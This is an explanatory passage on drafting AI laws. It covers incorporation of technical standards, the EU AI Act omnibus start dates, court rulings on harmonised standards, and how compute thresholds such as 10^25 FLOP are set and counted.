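Rules can refer to outdated standards for decades if agencies do not update them, as in US workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new federal safety agency, OSHA, two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual procedure, and OSHA adopted many in the early 1970s. Its overhead crane rule still refers to a 1967 standard. Its forklift rule requires new trucks to meet the design requirements of a 1969 standard, and OSHA did not propose adopting the current editions until 2022.

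An employer who buys a modern forklift will usually get one built to a later edition of the standard than the one the rule cites. OSHA's enforcement policy is not to penalise employers who follow a newer consensus standard that clearly protects workers at least as well. This is sensible, but the employer is still technically breaking the rule, and avoiding a penalty depends on an inspector's judgement.

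In Recommendation 2011-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, advised agencies to review incorporated standards regularly. For uncontroversial updates, it suggested direct final rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a rule that takes effect unless someone objects. Neither step helps an agency that lacks the staff to start it. A drafter who names an edition of a standard should therefore also specify which official must check for new editions and how often.

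The EU's two-level reference avoids some of this work because the Commission can cite a new European edition by decision, without amending the AI Act. The Commission still has to do this for each edition, so the EU can fall behind for the same reason as OSHA.

### State laws that follow the latest version

The federal rules on incorporation by reference do not apply to state legislatures, and several states have chosen references that change when the standard does. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes how state AI laws rely on two voluntary documents, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal agency that cannot itself require firms to follow the framework.

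| Law | What it refers to | Wording on versions |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | "latest version" of the NIST framework; no edition given for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Montana SB 212 | The same documents, for AI in critical infrastructure | "latest version" of the NIST framework; no edition given for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Texas HB 149 | NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework | "most recent version" of the profile |
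| California SB 53 | National standards, international standards and industry best practices | None |

The legal effect also differs by state. In Montana, the operator of a critical system must consider the framework when writing its risk policy. In Texas, a firm that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it also "substantially complies" with the profile. California only requires large developers to publish how they use standards, so revising a standard changes what they should discuss but not whether they have broken the law.

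NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 was still current when the Texas law took effect on 1 January 2026, so until then the laws that refer to the framework still pointed to the same text.

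When NIST issues a new version, state laws that refer to the "latest" one will refer to the new text from the day it is published. A Montana firm that wrote its policy around version 1.0 would have to consider the new text, with no transition period. A Texas firm in the middle of an internal review might find that its defence now depends on a document it has not read.

Federal politics can also change the effect of a state law that refers to a federal framework. Colorado's 2024 act addressed discrimination and let a firm use conformity with the latest NIST framework in its defence. If the act had survived, a revision that cut the framework's material on bias would have made that defence easier to obtain without any vote in Colorado.

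The Texas law refers to the generative AI profile that NIST wrote under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order five months before the state's governor signed the law. If NIST withdraws the profile without replacing it, "most recent version" might mean the last one published or nothing at all. Firms can instead follow "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", but the law doesn't specify whose recognition counts.

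Ohio has a better model in a 2018 law on data breaches, which gives firms a defence if their security programmes conform to frameworks such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Firms have one year from the publication of a framework's final revision to conform to it. A similar clause for AI could read: "A firm may rely on the previous version for one year after NIST publishes a new one." This would solve the timing problem, but the rule would still weaken if NIST published a weaker version.

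A legislature that wants to keep control of the standards' content can follow the EU's approach and have a state official accept each version. Fryc notes that one New York bill, S 1169, would let the attorney general designate which standards qualify, while most of the other bills leave that question open. Designation takes some staff time, and it would matter most if NIST revised its framework for political reasons.

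Technical standards can affect court cases even if a statute doesn't mention them. Fryc points out that judges already treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases. But compliance does not always protect a firm. Courts have refused to let it shield manufacturers from punitive damages when they resisted safer designs to save money or failed to warn of a known danger. A complete defence for following NIST's framework would therefore give firms more protection than ordinary liability law does, so drafters should include one only if they intend that result.

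### Three EU judgments

Private authorship also raises constitutional questions, which the EU's Court of Justice has addressed in three cases.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and the floors cracked. The contract relied on a standard that implemented a harmonised European standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the European standard. The EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has requested and cited "forms part of EU law", even though a private body wrote it and compliance is voluntary. But the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the rock was good enough under Irish contract law.

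The judgment means a court may have to decide what an unclear clause in EN 18286 means. It also made the Commission more responsible for the standards it cites. The Commission has since checked standards more strictly and cited them in formal decisions, which improves legal control but slows the process further. Drafters who plan to rely on standards should allow for that delay.

*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned the cigarette measurements that the EU's drafting manual uses as its example of a helpful reference. The EU's tobacco directive limits cigarette emissions and requires ISO methods to measure them. Under these methods, a machine draws the smoke while ventilation holes in the filter stay open. Smokers cover many of the holes with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine measures. A Dutch youth smoking prevention foundation asked the authorities to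 take such cigarettes off the market.

The court accepted that an EU law may require an ISO method. But it held that a standard made compulsory by law binds the general public only if the EU has published it in the Official Journal, which the EU had not done here. The standards could still bind tobacco companies, because the companies can get them from their national institutes. The standards did not bind the foundation, so the Dutch court had to judge the cigarettes without relying on the ISO method.

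Drafters of AI laws can avoid this problem by keeping a standard voluntary, as the AI Act does, or by publishing its text. The case also shows the danger of choosing a method only because it already exists. A law that required one benchmark as the test of an AI model's safety could have the same fault if the benchmark measured the model without the tools people give it in practice.

In the third case, the American non-profit Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, including their copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since citizens may need these texts to check whether a product complies with the law. It did not decide whether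 copyright can protect harmonised standards.

The ruling lets people ask the Commission for the standards, but it does not require the EU to publish them all in the Official Journal. The ruling also threatens the income of standards bodies, many of which sell their texts. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, have since sued the Commission over releasing harmonised standards that contain their material. The last-resort clause in the 2026 compromise on product laws covers cases where these bodies stop cooperating. A legislator who relies on standards should decide who pays for them if the public can read them free.

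A US federal appeals court faced the same question in 2023 and ruled that Public.Resource.Org may post standards that regulations have incorporated by reference, because posting them without profit is fair use.

### Who should settle questions of rights

Even if the public can read standards, the question of who should write them remains. Older standards deal mostly with physical matters, such as the strength of a crane hook, where engineers clearly have expertise. The AI Act extends the use of standards to risks to fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that earlier digital laws such as the GDPR took a different approach.

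Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Someone has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, and whether to compare wrong rejections or the overall share of each group that the firm invites to interview. Statistics can show how these measures differ and that satisfying one may mean failing the other. Choosing between them is a judgement about fairness, and Ojanen objects to leaving such questions to private bodies.

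The people who write the standards are not representative of those affected by them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Trade unions do take part, and the European Trade Union Confederation attended the Copenhagen meeting. But outsiders who want to follow the work have few documents to read.

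The European Ombudsman shares part of this concern. It records that a complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on the committee. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to address transparency in developing the standards.

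Defenders of the system reply that only the law is binding. Authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity, a government or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can refuse to cite it or cite it without particular clauses. An applicant can still sue under discrimination law, because the presumption covers only the AI Act. The *James Elliott* judgment supports this, since following a standard did not settle the builder's contract claim.

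This reply is legally correct but weaker in practice. Few authorities will use scarce staff to challenge a firm that has followed a cited standard, and rejected applicants rarely see the evidence they would need to sue. Sometimes the standard also has a legal effect beyond the presumption. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a firm that makes remote biometric identification systems can assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it needs an outside body to assess the product.

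But removing private standards would leave each firm to decide for itself what accuracy or fairness requires, which would give affected people even less of a say. Common specifications have one advantage over private standards, which is that a public body adopts them and everyone can read them. The Commission would still need outside experts to write them, and many would probably come from the same firms and institutes.

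A drafter can reduce the problem by separating how to measure a result from which results are acceptable. A standard can specify how to calculate the gap in results between men and women, how many test cases to use and what to record. The law, or an act that elected representatives can block, should determine which gap matters and how large it may be. If legislators cannot agree on a number, they can at least require the firm to publish its results for each group, so that regulators and courts do not have to rely on a certificate of compliance.

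## Setting a start date when the standards are not finished

A legislature that sets a start date for AI duties cannot order a standards committee to agree by then on how to measure bias. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but three weeks earlier CEN and CENELEC had adopted only one of the standards that explain how to meet them. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to prove that its accuracy was "appropriate" without an agreed test. It could have designed its own test, but would have had to wait to learn whether the authorities accepted it.

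A drafter who expects a standard to be late has three main options. For a duty to test models under an unfinished Standard 500, they might read:

- Fixed date: "This section applies from 1 January 2028."
- Trigger: "This section applies 12 months after the minister confirms that Standard 500 is available."
- Trigger with a latest date: the same words as the trigger, followed by "and in any case from 1 January 2029."

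If a duty starts on a fixed date and the standard is late, firms have to comply without it. Starting the duty only once the standard is ready avoids this, but the duty may then never begin, leaving the people it is meant to protect without its protection. It also creates an incentive to delay the standard, because many members of the AI Act's standards committee work for companies, some of which would gain from a later start. Adding a latest start date limits that gain, but firms may then still have to comply before the standard is ready.

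### The Commission's trigger

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would have started six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in the products in Annex I, such as lifts. Even without a decision, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) notes that this meant a delay of up to 16 months for Annex III.

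The Commission reasoned that standards, guidance, national authorities and assessment bodies were behind schedule, and that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It added the latest possible start dates so that the flexibility would last "only for a limited time".

The clause let the Commission count harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines as adequate measures, and it did not specify which requirements they had to cover. The Commission could therefore have confirmed readiness based on guidelines while the standard on bias was unfinished. A single decision would also have started all the duties together, although the standards were arriving one by one. A tighter clause would name the subjects to be covered and require a cited standard or a common specification for each. It could also start each duty separately, but firms would then have to follow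 a dozen dates.

The Commission did not compare its trigger with other designs. In its memorandum, it described the amendments as technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested" in an impact assessment. Parliament and the Council adopted a different option four months later.

### Working the trigger through

The table shows when the duties would have started under the Commission's proposal.

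| Commission confirms on | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 1 July 2028 |
| 2 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 |
| 1 November 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

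A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for the hiring software, because the six-month period would have ended after the latest date. For lifts, the same is true of a confirmation after 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, so there would have been about ten months in which a confirmation could change the start date for Annex III.

The table also shows that the trigger protected firms least when support came late, which is when they most needed protection. The hiring-software firm would have had six months to prepare if confirmation had come on 1 March 2027, but only one month if the support had arrived on 1 November 2027.

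### Why Parliament and the Council refused it

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both removed the trigger and made the Commission's latest possible start dates the fixed start dates.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) deletes the trigger and adds a recital under which the Commission should have the support measures ready in due time, "in order to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". The Commission had proposed delaying the duty until the support was ready, whereas Parliament wanted the Commission to deliver the support before the duty began.

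The Council otherwise "broadly maintained the thrust" of the proposal, according to its press text, reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Its public case was also about certainty. When ministers gave final approval on 29 June, Marilena Raouna of Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, said the new rules as a whole would provide greater legal certainty (reported in Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*).

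Two data protection bodies had raised the same point in January: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their concerns included whether a moveable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but they worried about fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the old timetable for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any delay short.

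The legislators made the start dates certain but chose the latest ones that the Commission's proposal allowed, so the duties can never start earlier than they would have under the trigger. If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, job applicants would have been protected three months sooner under the trigger, and lift users five months sooner.

That loss is probably small, because the drafts on bias and data quality had not yet gone to public consultation in July 2026, and a confirmation early in 2027 was unlikely. With fixed dates, companies on the committee can also no longer postpone the duties by working slowly. If they finish the standards late, they will have to comply without them. Given how late it was, Parliament and the Council made the better choice in fixing the dates.

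A trigger would have been more useful in the original Act of 2024. Only the legislators could move the dates in that Act, and their amendment took effect six days before the old deadline. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, a careful firm had to prepare for August 2026 while expecting that it would not have to comply then. A clause that delayed the duties automatically, but no later than a fixed date, would have spared firms much of this.

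### What the fixed dates left open

When the institutions reached their deal in May, the European Commission said the new sequence would help put standards in place before the rules apply. The law does little to guarantee this, because Parliament's request appears only in a recital, which says "in due time" without setting a date.

Some of the other support has deadlines, but they are late. Under the European Union's amended text, the Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how firms can combine the AI Act's checks with those of product law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The hiring-software firm may receive the monitoring guidance three months before its duties start, which is half the notice intended under the Commission's trigger.

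Another period ends too early. A recital allows assessment bodies already approved under product laws to check AI systems without a separate approval under the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026, the date of the amendment's entry into force. That permission expires in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Lift makers who want their systems checked in the last months before August 2028, when demand will be highest, will need a body that has obtained the new approval. Setting the period relative to the start of the duties would have served the purpose better.

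The legislators also postponed duties that do not depend on any standard. For example, Article 26 requires employers who use high-risk software to help choose between applicants to tell the applicants so. This duty moved to December 2027 with all the others, although the data protection authorities had suggested keeping the original date for rules of this kind. Employers can reply that they first need to know whether their software counts as high-risk, but Annex III usually makes that clear for software that ranks applicants.

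Postponing part of a law can also make it unclear whether provisions that rely on that part have any effect. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when someone takes a significant decision about them using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. It has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1. A rejected job applicant could argue that the right exists because the employer's software is on the list, and the employer could answer that no system is high-risk until December 2027. Before postponing a provision, a drafter should search the law for every use of the terms that provision defines.

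### Systems already on the market

A start date also has to settle what happens to systems that firms sold before it. The amended AI Act gives a different answer for each kind of duty:

| Rule | New systems | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
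| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As above | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Commission proposed giving existing generators until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule. Parliament wanted November 2026, and the institutions settled on 2 December 2026. Providers had four months to adapt, after which the same rule applied to everyone.

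The exemption for high-risk systems has no end date. According to a recital of the omnibus, it covers a "type and model". If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring program on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. An applicant the program rejects in 2032 will have less protection than one rejected by a competitor's newer product.

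There is a good argument for exempting lifts already installed in buildings, since their makers cannot easily rebuild them, but it is weaker for new copies of old software. The exemption rewards vendors for launching just before the deadline and avoiding later redesigns, even ones that would make the product fairer. Reed Smith notes that the data protection authorities objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021. A time limit on the exemption, like the one the Act sets for public authorities, would have removed most of the problem.

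The wording of the exemption is also flawed. The 2024 text exempted systems sold before 2 August 2026, although the duties for AI in products were due a year later. The omnibus replaced that date with a reference to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113", so the cut-off now moves with the start date. Using a moving reference within a single law is sensible, but Chapter III has no single start date, and its section on assessment bodies has applied since August 2025. The legislators clearly meant Sections 1 to 3 and should have written that.

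The exemption in Article 111 ends after "significant changes" in a system's design, although the Act defines a different term, "substantial modification". A recital of the 2024 Act explains that the two are equivalent in substance. Using the defined term in Article 111 would have made this explanation unnecessary.

### Radio equipment

The EU had dealt with a similar delay shortly before. In January 2022 it published Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which applies the Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity requirements to internet-connected devices such as phones, smartwatches and baby monitors. The duties were to start on 1 August 2024. The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in August 2022, and within a year it was clear they would not be ready in time.

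In 2023 the Commission postponed the start to 1 August 2025. It needed only another delegated act, which Parliament and the Council could have blocked but did not, and it published the change nine months before the old deadline. Device makers had far more warning than AI firms did in 2026 because the Commission could amend the date itself. A legislature can give officials a similar power and limit it: "The minister may, at least six months before this date, postpone it once by up to 12 months." Firms will lobby for the postponement, which is a reason to allow only one.

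CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 18031, in August 2024, the month the duties were originally due to begin. The Commission then found weaknesses in it. Some clauses let users choose not to set a password. The part on toys and childcare devices did not always ensure that parents control access, and the part on devices that handle money accepted methods of securing updates that the Commission considered insufficient on their own.

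In January 2025 the Commission cited EN 18031 with restrictions instead of sending it back, so following the standard creates no presumption of conformity on the restricted points. A maker whose device works without a password has to go to an outside assessment body. Most other makers could rely on the standard and had six months to do so. The restrictions let the Commission keep the new date without giving the faulty clauses legal effect, but they made extra work for makers of the affected devices. The Commission could do the same with a late AI standard that is mostly sound.

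The Cyber Resilience Act covers the same devices as the radio rule, and many others. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, and its recitals call on the Commission to repeal or amend the radio rule to avoid an overlap. If the radio rule ends on that day, it will have applied for 28 months. The two dates must match, because an earlier repeal would leave a gap and a later one would put devices under both sets of requirements. Before drafters postpone a duty that another law is due to replace, they should consider that each postponement shortens the time in which the duty has any effect.

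### China's paired rule and standard

China avoided this problem with its rules on labelling AI-generated content by finishing both the regulation and a technical standard before either took effect. The authorities published the two drafts together for comment in September 2024 and issued the final versions by March 2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

The regulation, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, requires services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the details. For example, the height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. Companies had the complete requirements about six months before they had to comply.

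This was easier for China than it would be for the EU. The Cyberspace Administration worked on both texts and could time them together, while the European Commission can only ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard and then judge the result. The Chinese standard is compulsory, so a company cannot choose another method. Labelling is also a narrow subject. An agency can settle the size of a label in months, but would have more trouble deciding how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is acceptable.

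Part of the Chinese method does not depend on state control, however. The Chinese authorities set the start date when the standard was complete, whereas the EU fixed its date in 2024, when the standards were only drafts. An EU legislator could come close to the Chinese sequence by passing the principles first and leaving the start date to a later act, with a latest possible start date in case that act is never passed. Common specifications would give the Commission control over both the text and the timing.

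### Time without repair

A common criticism of the omnibus is that it delays the law without fixing it. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, describes the Commission's proposal as leaving the Act's risk categories and substantive obligations unchanged and dealing with "implementation and timing". If the obligations themselves were the problem, moving them to 2027 would only postpone it.

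The criticism is partly unfair to the final text, which legislators changed a good deal. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to its own law, and let approved assessment bodies apply once instead of twice. These changes address the overlaps that firms complained about.

The criticism is right about the standards. The omnibus gives their lateness as a main reason for the delay, yet it sets no new deadline for CEN and CENELEC and does not oblige the Commission to write common specifications if they fail. It also adds to their work, because a recital asks the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws. These standards are meant to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet.

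The legislators could have tied the new dates to a decision by the Commission, with a clause such as "If no harmonised standard covering Article 10 has been cited by 2 June 2027, the Commission shall adopt common specifications by 2 September 2027." The Commission would then have had to plan for the standard being late, and firms would have known the latest date by which they would have either a standard or common specifications.

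The Act's rules for general-purpose models offer another way to deal with late guidance. The code of practice that details them was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties started. The start date did not move, but the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026. Developers had to comply from the first day but had a year to correct mistakes before they risked a fine. A similar grace period would have suited the high-risk duties that firms can meet without a standard, such as keeping logs and telling people that software is being used to assess them. Without a fixed date for the missing standards, firms may reasonably expect the legislators to postpone again, and those that prepared for August 2026 have already seen that competitors that waited were no worse off.

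## Setting a compute threshold

A drafter has to decide which models a duty covers as well as when it begins. Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or the law presumes that it does. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

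### Why drafters chose compute

A legislator who wants safety tests before release needs a criterion that developers can check before release. Large training runs take months of planning, and developers have to reserve the chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should make that estimate before the main training run starts, when there is no model yet whose abilities they could measure.

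Compute has also tracked capability. Larger models trained on more data have usually been more capable, and a count of training operations combines size and data in a single number. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tested the link on language models whose training compute it knew. It held back the figure for some of them and estimated it from benchmark scores. The estimates were rough, off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the models' training compute varied by a factor of more than 50.

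*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) describes compute as the common first metric for finding models that need closer oversight. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and has kept the option of using other criteria later.

### What each figure does in law

| Figure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Indicates that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text |
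| 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Defines a frontier model, with no procedure for contesting it |

The 10^23 figure has the weakest effect, because the guidelines bind only the Commission. The Commission chose it to fit a recital of the AI Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models of about that size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23.

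The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). About three months later it raised the figure tenfold, because several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it decided were unrepresentative. The threshold therefore depended heavily on which models officials put in their sample.

A model can exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

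The 10^25 figure is in the AI Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the provision as it stood after the 2026 amendment, has the same number as the 2024 text. Under *Article 52*, from the same copy, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because it lacks high-impact capabilities, which are roughly those of the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission looks for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model still presents a risk even if safeguards reduce it. The extra duties, such as evaluating the model and securing it against theft, apply while the Commission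 decides.

American drafters settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used it for its reporting duty. The Biden administration's AI export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, used it to define "controlled models", but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In California, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when they release one and must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

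### Working out a model's compute

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for a standard language model:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

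One of the Commission's eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22, which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model. Another example has only 600 million parameters, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its estimated compute is about 1.3 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

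Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so by the formula each training token takes about 2.4 trillion operations, and training reaches 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI puts the model's total training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model therefore crossed the EU threshold roughly a quarter of the way through training, which triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Its total is 38% of California's threshold, so it is not a frontier model there.

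The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers can instead calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days, and 100,000 do so in less than two and a half days.

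The guidelines accept either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 after using as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. A drafter who wants a firmer boundary could require developers to treat a model as covered if the upper end of their estimate crosses the threshold.

### What a developer has to count

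A compute threshold is hard to apply unless the law defines which operations count. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counted towards 10^25 | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards |
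| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training any other model whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments whose results the developer discards |

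Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is not mentioned by name in the Commission's annex on counting. The general rule covers it, however, because the attempts are training data that the model generates for itself. How the rule treats discarded attempts can decide whether a model crosses the line. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters:

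| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Main training run on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating 8 trillion tokens of attempted answers | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best tenth of those answers | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.5 × 10^24 |

Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, a third of the compute needed to train on one. Total compute is just over 10^25 operations. If the developer could leave out the compute used to generate the nine-tenths of the text it discarded, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

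The exception for imitation leaves a larger loophole. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total, although much of the small model's ability may come from it. A laboratory could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, never release it, and sell a distilled version that counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The exception has a practical purpose, because a firm that distils someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it. A drafter could close much of the loophole by applying the exception only where another company trained the large model.

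The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold through later updates. The Commission says another firm that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

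California's act defines the count differently. It names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the total excludes compute used to generate data for the main training run. It also covers "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act's figure covers only floating-point ones. A developer could therefore reduce its European count by training partly in integer arithmetic, which uses fewer computing resources but is less precise.

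### How a fixed figure drifts

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the world's largest training run would equal only a tenth of the largest run's compute about 17 months later. In 2023 the largest known run, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used five times the AI Act's threshold. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified by September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold.

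More firms can now afford to reach the old compute threshold. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They started from Epoch AI's data on notable models released between 2017 and 2023 and projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

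They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Because the size of the largest training run was uncertain, they varied its share of the total between about 5% and 50% across 1,000 simulations. The table gives the median results, with the range containing 90% of the simulations in brackets.

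| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of results are running totals, while the last covers only one year's releases, so it is fairer to compare new models in a single year. In 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would catch about 48 new models, compared with 15 for a threshold tied to the largest run. The number of new models above any fixed threshold grows each year, but at a slowing rate.

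Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside its ranges. This is a weak test, since the method uses data from those years. Later data provide a better one. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and the midpoint between the forecast's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. A separate Epoch AI projection gives around 30 models over the 10^26 line by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

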